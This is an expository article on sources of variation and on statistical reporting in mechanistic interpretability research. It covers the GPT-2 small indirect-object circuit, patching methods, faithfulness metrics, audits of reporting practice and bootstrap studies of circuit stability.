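# Statistical reporting and uncertainty in mechanistic interpretability experiments

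## What can vary in a mechanistic interpretability experiment?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Developers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the steps the network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering those steps as reverse engineering in three stages: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it.

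A typical finding is that some 26 components carry out a certain behaviour, or that a certain unit responds to words beginning with S. Each finding depends on random draws and on a researcher's decisions, and might have been different if those had been different. Estimating how much a finding might change is an ordinary statistical problem, the kind medical researchers address with error bars. Applying error bars here requires knowing how the experiments work.

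### Four kinds of experiment

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, an attention head being a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

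The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues scored it by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size means the model considers "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

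To find the heads responsible, they needed a comparison prompt without the clue, a counterfactual prompt. Theirs kept the sentence and put in three unrelated names, for example:

> When Alice and Peter went to the store, Mark gave a drink to

No name repeats in the counterfactual prompt, so nothing in it singles out an answer. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both prompts, records one head's activations (its internal values) on the counterfactual, and inserts them into the run on the original prompt. If the logit difference drops, that head was carrying information the task needs. Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement called path patching, in which the inserted values act only along chosen routes through the network. The heads that mattered and the connections between them make up a circuit, which in their study includes 26 of the model's 144 heads.

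Sparse autoencoders divide the model into finer units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active units out of many. These units are called latents, and analysts usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a latent that seems to stand for "starts with S" but stays inactive on the word "short", because a latent specific to that word is active instead. Someone who read only the texts that most strongly activate the "starts with S" latent could easily miss this exception.

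A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also use something correlated with the property, such as how common the word is. Barez and colleagues therefore do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues do include it, as a search for the parts that match a concept chosen in advance.

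Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. To reduce flattery, a researcher might average the model's activations over flattering replies, subtract the average over frank ones, and then subtract a multiple of that difference from the activations while the model writes. The change in behaviour depends on the size of the multiple.

### From one prompt to a published claim

Wang and colleagues made many decisions before they had a result for the IOI circuit. They made their prompts from 15 templates (sentences with slots to fill), each with the names in two orders. They filled the slots from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. In the path patching, they averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts, and a different set of pairs would have given a somewhat different average.

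The choice of templates matters more than the choice of names. In all 15 templates, two people are together and one gives or says something to the other. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name ("Mary had a good day"), the model's behaviour changed, before any search for a circuit. Its average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time, up from under 1%.

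The counterfactual prompt can also vary. Wang and colleagues used three random names, which removes both the identity of the repeated name and the fact that any name repeats. Swapping only Mary and John would have kept the repetition in both prompts, so a head that only detects that some name occurs twice would have shown no effect. Researchers face a similar choice when they test the circuit alone, because they must replace the output of every head outside it. Wang and colleagues tried zeros, found the results noisy, and settled on each head's average output over three-name prompts from the same template.

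They also decided what counted as a part. The model's other main components, its MLP layers, kept running throughout, although the model cannot do the task with all the MLPs after the first one off. And they had to draw a line somewhere. When they disabled the three heads that do most of the name copying, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Of these backups they kept eight, using a cut-off of a 2% effect, and they call this choice arbitrary themselves. (They add that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.)

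The circuit alone reaches a published 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of closeness that researchers call faithfulness. Faithfulness depends on the metric as well as the circuit, and even the model's own success rate depends on how answers are scored. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small got 99.3% of prompts right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the same model and task through sparse features, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two figures need not conflict, because Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name outscored the wrong one, and a stricter rule or different templates could well lower the count.

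These results come from one trained copy of GPT-2 small. A number called the seed sets the random weights that training starts from, and a copy trained from another seed might solve the task with other heads. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium and found that a small set of heads drove the answer there too, but not all of them attended to the two names.

Other methods add further sources of variation. A sparse autoencoder has its own training seed, and a probe may too. The probe also depends on which labelled examples were collected. Both have hyperparameters, which researchers set before training. For example, one common type of autoencoder has a set number of latents that can be active at once, and Barez and colleagues cite values from 32 to 150. Researchers often use a language model to write a description of each latent, and a language model to judge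 how well the description predicts when the latent is active, which gives an autointerpretability score. Using a different judge model or giving it different instructions may change the score.

Finally, researchers choose which examples to show. Wang and colleagues illustrate four of their eight backup heads and acknowledge that the eight behave in diverse ways. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often show carefully selected examples without reporting failures or coverage.

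These decisions combine into many possible analyses. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint on this same task and model, lists only settings that already occur in published code: seven objectives for finding the circuit, seven ways of switching off parts of the model, four counterfactuals, four metrics, three cut-offs, two prompt variants and five seeds. Excluding duplicate combinations, there are 18,480 ways to run the analysis.

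### The quantity of interest and the estimate

For a single pair of prompts there is nothing uncertain about a patching effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that a researcher can compute it exactly by running the network with and without the replacement. Uncertainty comes in because the claim is about more than Mary and John. Write $S(x, x')$ for the effect of patching one component on prompt $x$ with counterfactual $x'$. What the researcher wants is the average over the whole population of such pairs,

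$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[S(x, x')],$$

and what the researcher has is the average over the $n$ pairs actually run,

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i, x'_i).$$

The uncertainty in a result depends on which population the result is meant to describe. If the population is "prompts from these 15 templates", 100,000 prompts give a very precise estimate of the average. If it is "English sentences with an indirect object", the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 100,000, because prompts from one template resemble each other. If the claim is about language models of this size in general, the sample size is one, because only one model was tested.

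Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference by 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on five unrelated prompts, so the estimate is 2.0. The table applies the basic statistical terms to these invented numbers. The Jaccard index compares sets, so its row uses two invented circuits.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of single values from their mean | 0.79 |
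| Standard error | Typical distance of the sample mean from the true mean: standard deviation divided by √n | 0.79 / √5 = 0.35; with 200 prompts and the same spread, 0.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | A range from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples | 1.0 to 3.0, if the effects follow a bell curve |
| Bootstrap | Redraw the data with replacement many times, repeat the analysis, and look at the spread of the results | One redraw (1.0, 1.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.0) has mean 2.1; the middle 95% of redraws have means from 1.4 to 2.6 |
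| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the size of the mean | 0.79 / 2.0 = 0.40 |
| Jaccard index | Items two sets share, divided by items in either | Two circuits of 26 heads with 20 in common: 20 / 32 = 0.63 |

People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which are the first two rows. Adding prompts shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because the standard deviation describes how much the effect differs from prompt to prompt. The bootstrap range is narrower than the confidence interval above it, and it is too narrow because there are only five values. However, the bootstrap also works where no formula exists, such as for a whole circuit.

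A circuit is less stable than an average because each component is either included or excluded. With a cut-off of 2%, a head with an estimated effect of 2.1% is included and one at 1.9% is excluded, but a new set of prompts can reverse this. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components by Mahale's count, and patching them one at a time is slow, so many researchers estimate all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which adds approximation error.

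### Sampling variation, analysts' choices and non-identifiability

Sampling variation is how much results differ when the same procedure is run on a new draw of data. It shrinks as the sample grows. Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure it for circuits. They resampled the prompts 100 times, reran the entire search each time, and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index. The circuits differed substantially across resamples.

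Sensitivity to the analyst's choices is how much results change when the procedure changes but the data stay the same. More data will not remove it. For example, replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with an average are different interventions, and with unlimited prompts the estimated effect of each would converge to its own value. A confidence interval for one effect, however narrow, therefore provides no information about the other.

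The same part of an experiment can involve both a random draw and a choice. For example, the three names in a counterfactual are drawn at random, but using three new names instead of swapping the old two is a choice. The word "seed" can also refer to different things. A training seed picks one network, or one autoencoder, out of all those that the same training could have produced, whereas the seed in Mahale's grid only picks the prompts. A statement that a result held across five seeds could refer to either kind.

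A deeper problem is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations meet the field's own criteria and would still meet them with unlimited data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A search of every possible subnetwork found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of the 85 had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Two binary inputs allow only four cases, apart from some added noise, so more data could not have singled out one explanation.

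The authors acknowledge that these are toy networks and that large language models may differ, but they argue that somebody would have to show why the problem goes away with size. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They also accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model.

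The IOI study shows slight signs of the same thing. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, and it was at least as faithful as their 26-head circuit. Its logit difference was off from the full model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. They preferred the larger circuit because it stayed closer to the full model when they removed heads from both the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the most damaging removals, both circuits failed badly.

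In the 2026 paper, Méloux and colleagues warn that a circuit can change from one resample to the next because of non-identifiability, a small sample or a rough approximation, so the change alone doesn't prove non-identifiability. Stability doesn't prove that a circuit is unique either, because a search procedure that breaks ties the same way every time will return the same circuit on every resample, even if dozens of others fit equally well.

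## How often do papers report that variation?

Searches found no count of how many interpretability papers report several seeds, error bars or confidence intervals, so there is no reliable percentage to give for the field. Such a count may exist, but the published audits measure other things, such as whether authors state the assumptions behind a causal claim. The evidence comes from a conference checklist that authors fill in about their own work, an audit of causal claims, two narrower reviews of sparse autoencoder research, and individual papers.

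The closest thing to a count covers all of machine learning. In 2019, the NeurIPS conference had authors fill in a reproducibility checklist when they submitted a paper. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that for 87% of papers the authors saw value in clearly defining their metrics and statistics, but for 36% they answered that error bars did not apply to their results. The paper describes this combination as surprising, though some of the 36% were presumably theoretical papers without experiments.

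For many of the checklist questions, papers with a "Yes" answer had a higher acceptance rate. This may be because careful authors write better papers, but the pattern also gives authors a reason to prefer "Yes". Only 34% of reviewers said the answers were useful for evaluating a submission.

### What counts as "Yes" on the checklist

NeurIPS authors now print the checklist at the end of the paper. Question 7 is whether they report error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. They answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a short justification. They should answer "N/A" if the paper has no experiments, and "Yes" if the results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support the main claims.

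Under the guidelines, authors should also state which sources of variation the error bars capture (such as the split between training and test data or the random starting weights), how they calculated the bars, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. However, authors choose which sources to vary, and the guidelines set no minimum number of runs.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), who propose a new type of sparse autoencoder in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, answer "Yes" because they ran three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. That is a fair answer under the guidelines, but the same one-line justification would fit very different experiments. For example, a researcher could train an autoencoder three times with the same hyperparameters and language model, then test each copy on the same texts. The standard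 deviation would then measure only the randomness of training, and the result might still change a great deal with other prompts.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the reported figure to about six times that figure.

Other answers to question 7 show that a tally of them would reveal little. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a fuller justification, which cites bootstrap intervals, results across seeds, and appendices explaining how the authors calculated the intervals and compared the seeds. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) answers "No" on the grounds that all the error bars are much smaller than the effects and all the effects are statistically significant, so the authors must have calculated the error bars. A tally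 would group this paper with those that have no statistics at all, and would count a three-seed standard deviation the same as a full set of bootstrap intervals.

### What "seed" covers from one paper to the next

Even when a paper reports several seeds, readers have to check what the seeds changed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), three seeds change the prompt split, the directions the researchers planted in the model's activations, and the starting point of a trained search for such directions, which covers much more than retraining one component.

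*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which reports results for pairs of models, is unusually explicit about variation. Each of its five seeds redraws the prompts that define each interpretability tool, the prompts available for adapting the tool to a task, a training split, and the random directions used as a control. The evaluation prompts stay fixed. The researchers also computed 95% intervals in two ways, by resampling pairs of models and by resampling the models themselves. Resampling models accounts for the fact that pairs sharing a model are not independent, which is also true of prompts sharing a template. It gave intervals two to three times wider, and the researchers used these throughout.

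Their first run also shows how a single seed can mislead. Seed 0 used the first few task prompts in order, while the other four seeds used a random draw. For the sentiment task, the first few prompts were all positive reviews, and performance dipped instead of rising steadily as the researchers added prompts. The dip did not appear with the other seeds. If the researchers had run only seed 0, they might have published the dip as a finding.

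Results can also vary when the seed is fixed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes rerunning one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor. Several detection scores changed by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper therefore reports configuration results only as averages over many configurations.

### Reasons for reporting a single run

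Some researchers treat a large test set as a substitute for several seeds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), on how language models represent whether an answer is correct, uses three seeds for its classification experiments but one fixed seed for steering and other causal tests. The paper's reason is that 617 held-out examples give the steering test enough statistical power. But a large sample doesn't measure the effect of changing the seed, which would, for example, put different questions in the training split.

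In the same paper's classification results, low variation across seeds in one experiment did not guarantee low variation in another. The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.02 for probe accuracy (measured as area under the curve) in 10 of 11 models, but about 0.20 in two models when the researchers moved a probe from one dataset to another.

A better way to defend a single-seed result is to repeat the experiment with more seeds. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits of attention heads. Its control disabled randomly chosen heads, with the same number per layer as in the circuit. The researchers first chose these heads with one seed, then tried eight more seeds on each of two models. For OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.40 percentage points, and the original value was the median. For Pythia 1B, however, the apparent effect from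 the original seed depended mostly on which heads were chosen. The researchers had run three further controls to explain that effect and found no consistent mechanism.

They conclude that one seed is enough when a random control has a small effect in one direction, as it usually did in their experiments. That seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but they needed the extra seeds to tell the two models apart.

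Sometimes a study uses a single seed by design. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) started six sparse autoencoders from the same seed so that they could be compared latent by latent. Autoencoders with different seeds learn different latents, so latent number 500 in one would not correspond to latent number 500 in another. Limited computing power did restrict the length of training, to 12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on one consumer graphics card, while Google's published autoencoders were trained on billions. Varying the training seed of the language model itself is harder, because developers usually release only one trained copy.

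Single runs are therefore not always careless. The reader still needs to know that a result comes from one run, and why.

### An audit of causal claims

The checklist relies on authors to assess their own work. The most systematic outside assessment is *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), an audit of how interpretability researchers support causal claims. It focuses on identification assumptions, the conditions under which an observed effect singles out the claimed cause.

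If patching a head lowers the logit difference on the IOI task, concluding that the head belongs to the mechanism requires assuming, among other things, that the patch did not activate a normally inactive route through the network. Lin and Liu call this assumption pathway exclusivity, and high faithfulness does not test it. They cite a 2024 paper in which Makelov and colleagues patched what appeared to be the correct direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Patching an orthogonal direction produced the same change, so the effect did not prove that they had found the correct one.

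Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network's internals to a simple causal model). One coder searched the main text of each paper and rated it on four points. Two other people then independently rated 30 papers, which shows how much the ratings depend on the rater. The table shows both sets of results. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

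| Point rated | Result for the 10 papers | Agreement on the 30 papers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract makes a causal claim and gives its basis | 0 did; 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 an implicit one | 80% | 0.56 |
| Dedicated section on identification assumptions | 0 had one; 6 had a partial discussion | 57% | 0.26 |
| Falsifiability test | 0 had one; 3 had a sensitivity analysis only | 77% | 0.52 |
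| A metric such as faithfulness stands in for stated assumptions | 5 did this fully, 3 partly | 77% | 0.43 |

None of the 30 papers received the code for a dedicated section on assumptions either. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust finding, but it is much weaker than it looks, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research strand, venue and year. They could not have seen a section in the body of the paper. The zero out of ten is better evidence, because that coder searched the main text.

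On the fourth point, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a metric in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved coding disagreements. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did so, compared with only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on the pitfalls of patching has made researchers who use it more careful. When another person recoded the same 30 records, agreement with the strict ratings was hardly better than chance for assumptions (a kappa of 0.08) and low for substitution (0.25).

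The sample also limits the conclusions, because a different ten papers could easily have given different counts. Lin and Liu picked the papers to cover the main methods and include well-known work, and they state that the counts are not estimates of prevalence. Only two of the ten clearly separated metrics from assumptions, and the main purpose of both was to criticise methods.

Some individual ratings are also open to dispute. Lin and Liu rate the IOI study as having no falsifiability test, and the first assumption they give for activation patching is that the circuit accounts for every causal pathway. But Wang and colleagues, who ran the IOI study, published both the backup heads and the removals on which their circuit failed, so another coder might well have rated the study "partial". Lin and Liu also describe the study as patching 10 heads, but the circuit has 26.

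None of the four points concerns error bars. A researcher could state every identification assumption and still report one run on one set of prompts. A very narrow confidence interval also doesn't rule out that a patching effect acted through an unexpected pathway. The audit is therefore more relevant to non-identifiability than to sampling variation. Its closest link to error bars is sensitivity analysis, which three of the ten papers included in some form.

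### The disclosure proposal

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS and similar conferences to add five requirements to their checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
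5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu take econometrics as their model, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an outcome have to state what would make the comparison valid. They do not want to import any particular econometric method, but they would have the IOI study state its assumptions that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour.

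Lin and Liu consider three objections to their requirements. The first is that interpretability is engineering, so causal standards are out of place. They reply that researchers who hold this view can avoid the requirements by describing their results without causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature in a young field. They reply that researchers already make these assumptions, whether or not they write them down. The third, that authors would paste in boilerplate, is harder to answer. Lin and Liu suggest guidance to help reviewers tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones, but a sufficient answer can be short, as question 7 shows. Even the fourth and most demanding requirement lets authors describe a possible test without running it.

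### Two reviews of sparse autoencoder research

Noël's audit is smaller and more specific. To find out how much a latent matters, researchers often switch it off and measure how much the model's output changes. A latent is active at many tokens, so they have to choose where to measure, and they usually choose the token where it is most active. That token can differ from one autoencoder to the next, and Noël's experiments indicate that this accounts for most of the apparent difference between autoencoders in how much a latent matters.

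Noël looked for published papers that switch off one latent at a time and report the size of the effect, and confirmed five. Noël checked whether each one states the token at which the researchers measured the effect, and whether they divided the effect by the size of the change they had made to the activations. According to Noël's summary, none of the five reports the token position, but the accompanying table lists "one curated token" for Templeton and colleagues' 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. None clearly reports the division, although the question does not directly apply to the measure that Gao and colleagues used in one of the five.

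Five papers are too few to support a percentage, and Noël does not give one. Noël does make the selection rule explicit, naming four other papers and explaining that they were excluded because they measure effects in other ways. AI agents helped read the papers, and Noël reports checking each one's methodology against the original.

An audit like this also can't show what researchers did. Noël expects that some applied these controls without reporting them, and admits to leaving the position out of an earlier draft because "it did not look like a choice". Unlike omissions due to cost or statistical power, this type of omission happens when authors don't notice that they have chosen a setting, and a general question about error bars won't prompt them to report it.

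van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe the appendix to their study of autointerpretability scores as a survey of evaluation practice. It is a discussion of earlier work, without a defined sample, coding or counts, so it cannot show how many researchers report their settings. What it does establish is that the literature had already documented many reasons why scores differ. Larger autoencoders tend to score lower, and so do later layers. Describing a latent from only its most strongly activating texts gives a specific description that misses much of its behaviour, while random examples give a more varied picture. A larger model writes better descriptions, and a smaller judge gives lower scores on some of the metrics.

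From their own experiments, van der Ben and colleagues derive a minimum reporting checklist. Authors would state:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- how many activating examples they used and how they selected them
- how many independent draws of examples they made, with an admission if there was only one
- the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions
- at least one measure of how stable the scores are

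This list is more useful to a reader than question 7 because each item refers to something that can change a score. The one notable gap is the judge model, which the appendix includes among the known influences. Van der Ben and colleagues built the list from what they had varied in their experiments, and they kept the judge fixed.

### Four landmark papers

Four of the papers in these audits are among the best known in the field: the IOI study; Conmy and colleagues' 2023 paper on ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits; Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper on monosemanticity, the idea that a latent should stand for a single concept; and Templeton and colleagues' application of the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet. The table combines Lin and Liu's ratings with those of Noël, who did not rate the two circuit papers.

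| Paper | Identification assumptions | Falsifiability test | Metric in place of assumptions | Token where the effect was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (IOI) | Partial discussion | No | Yes | Not rated |
| Conmy and colleagues (ACDC) | None stated | No | Yes | Not rated |
| Bricken and colleagues | None stated | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Templeton and colleagues | None stated | No | Yes | One curated token |

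These four landmark papers are examples, and they weren't randomly chosen. They all date from 2022 to 2024, and they may be more exploratory than typical work because papers become landmarks by introducing a method or a striking result. Several of the 2026 papers above use repeated seeds or report bootstrap intervals, but they weren't randomly chosen either, so comparing the two groups doesn't show that reporting has improved.

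The ratings also omit details that some of these authors reported well. Wang and colleagues stated how many templates, prompts and prompt pairs they used, so a reader can judge how far their averages apply, which a "Yes" to question 7 alone would not allow.

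## How much does a circuit change with the prompts and settings?

Circuits can vary a lot with the prompts and search method used to find them. When Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompts at random and reran the search, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. If both circuits in a pair are the same size, that means about 28% of the connections in one are missing from the other. When they changed the search method instead, two circuits sometimes shared only one connection. Some of this variation comes from the prompts, some from the analyst's settings, and some from how researchers measure overlap.

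### How a search produces a circuit

The circuits in these studies consist of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. An automated search scores every edge on every pair of prompts, averages each edge's scores, and selects edges by their averages.

The score is the effect of activation patching on a single edge. For edge $e$, prompt $x$ and counterfactual $x'$, it is

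$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, z'_e) - Y(x, z_e),$$

where $Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference, $z_e$ is the activation that the edge carries on the original prompt, and $z'_e$ is the one it carries on the counterfactual. This score is exact, but it takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 1,000 prompts, that is about 65 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the score from a gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes when the input to a component changes slightly:

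$$S_{\text{EAP}} = (z'_e - z_e)^\top \, \nabla Y(x).$$

EAP takes the gradient at the component that receives the edge. Two forward runs and one backward run per prompt are enough to score every edge. The estimate is good if the output changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from $z_e$ to $z'_e$. If the output is flat near $z_e$ and steep further along, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even though patching it would change the output.

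Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with a version that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the two prompts:

$$S_{\text{EAP-IG}} = (z'_e - z_e)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla Y\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the lists of numbers the model converts the words into, because words cannot be blended. Hanna and colleagues used five points. EAP-IG gave circuits at least as faithful as EAP's on the six tasks they tried in GPT-2 small, but it is still an approximation. On the IOI task, scored by logit difference, circuits based on exact patching soon reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while circuits from both approximations levelled off at about 0.6.

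*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the simplest selection rule, which is to rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep the top $k$. Hanna and colleagues instead add edges with a greedy search, then delete any that aren't on a path from the input to the output. This deletion step can turn a small scoring error into a large structural one. On subject-verb agreement (SVA), where the model has to choose a verb that fits a singular or plural noun, it removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. The other methods avoided this because they gave a high score to one essential edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

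### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Before anyone had measured how much circuits change, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that a fixed circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers test it. Testing it means ablating, or replacing, the activations outside the circuit. The paper lists six choices about how to do this and compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

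Their main example is the 26-head IOI circuit, with its published faithfulness of 87%. They kept the circuit and changed the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from one counterfactual prompt instead of an average over many | Lower (statistically significant only when ablating heads) |
| Ablate at every word instead of only where the circuit specifies | Lower |
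| Average over more counterfactual prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than with the other name order |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and word positions but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at specific word positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. They point out that this score would have made Wang and colleagues less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

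Some of these choices have no correct answer because they change what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the proportion of previous characters that are "x". One of the transformer's edges carries only the position of each character. If a researcher replaces that edge's activation with zeros (zero ablation), the position is lost and the program fails, so the edge belongs to the circuit. If the replacement comes from another input, the position stays the same and the edge is unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues tested search algorithms that use replacements from other inputs, but they judged the results against the zero-ablation circuit, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit defined by replacements from other inputs, all three algorithms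 recovered it perfectly.

Faithfulness also varies from prompt to prompt, even when the test stays the same. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues see this as a failure of the circuit, which matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

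Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are largely benign. Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so it can become very large when the full model's is close to zero. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.00 on one prompt and the circuit's is 3.50, while on another prompt they are 0.01 and 0.51. The circuit is off by 0.50 both times, but its faithfulness is 88% on the first prompt and 5,100% on the second. Averaging the two percentages gives about 2,600%, while dividing the average logit differences gives 100%. This is why the order of averaging matters so much in the table above.

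Wu and colleagues found this pattern in real circuits. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit several prompts, and still found extreme scores. The worst scores came from prompts on which the full model's response was small. The undivided difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They therefore recommend averaging over prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did.

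That explains the scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but not all of Miller and colleagues' complaint. According to Wu and colleagues, when the model responds weakly, the important edges shrink more than the unimportant ones, so a circuit of fixed size really does contain a smaller share of the total effect on those prompts. Dividing averages can also hide errors, as in the example above, where the circuit was wrong on both prompts and still scored 100%. A plot of the plain differences would show the errors without the extreme scores.

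### Redrawing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues studied the circuit itself, rather than the test, on three tasks: IOI, SVA and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The researchers used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer and larger model from Meta) and the version of it that Meta trained to follow instructions.

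In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean (a coefficient of variation of 0.5). When the scores were approximated with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to a quantity that already varies between prompts.

Variation between prompts does not on its own make the average unreliable, though Méloux and colleagues call this situation "statistically precarious". With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of its value if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. Errors of that size matter only for edges whose averages are close to the cut-off.

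To see how much this changes the circuits, they reran the EAP-IG search on 100 bootstrap resamples, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. They didn't paraphrase the SVA prompts, which are very simple. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
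| GPT-2 small, SVA | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SVA | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SVA | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Published average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The published averages do not all cover the same cases. Over the five rows with a value in every column, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the contrast is larger than the published averages suggest. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on SVA also raises the averages in the first two columns. The circuit that Méloux and colleagues list for that model and task under their usual settings has only one edge.

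Oddly, resampling the same prompts with replacement changed the circuits more than using new ones. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as evidence that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives a change of wording. Repeated prompts in the bootstrap samples should not explain the difference. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original dataset (the expected share is $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$, which approaches $1 - 1/e$), and the rest are repeats. But bootstrap averages vary about as much as averages over new samples of the same size, so the two methods should have given roughly similar results.

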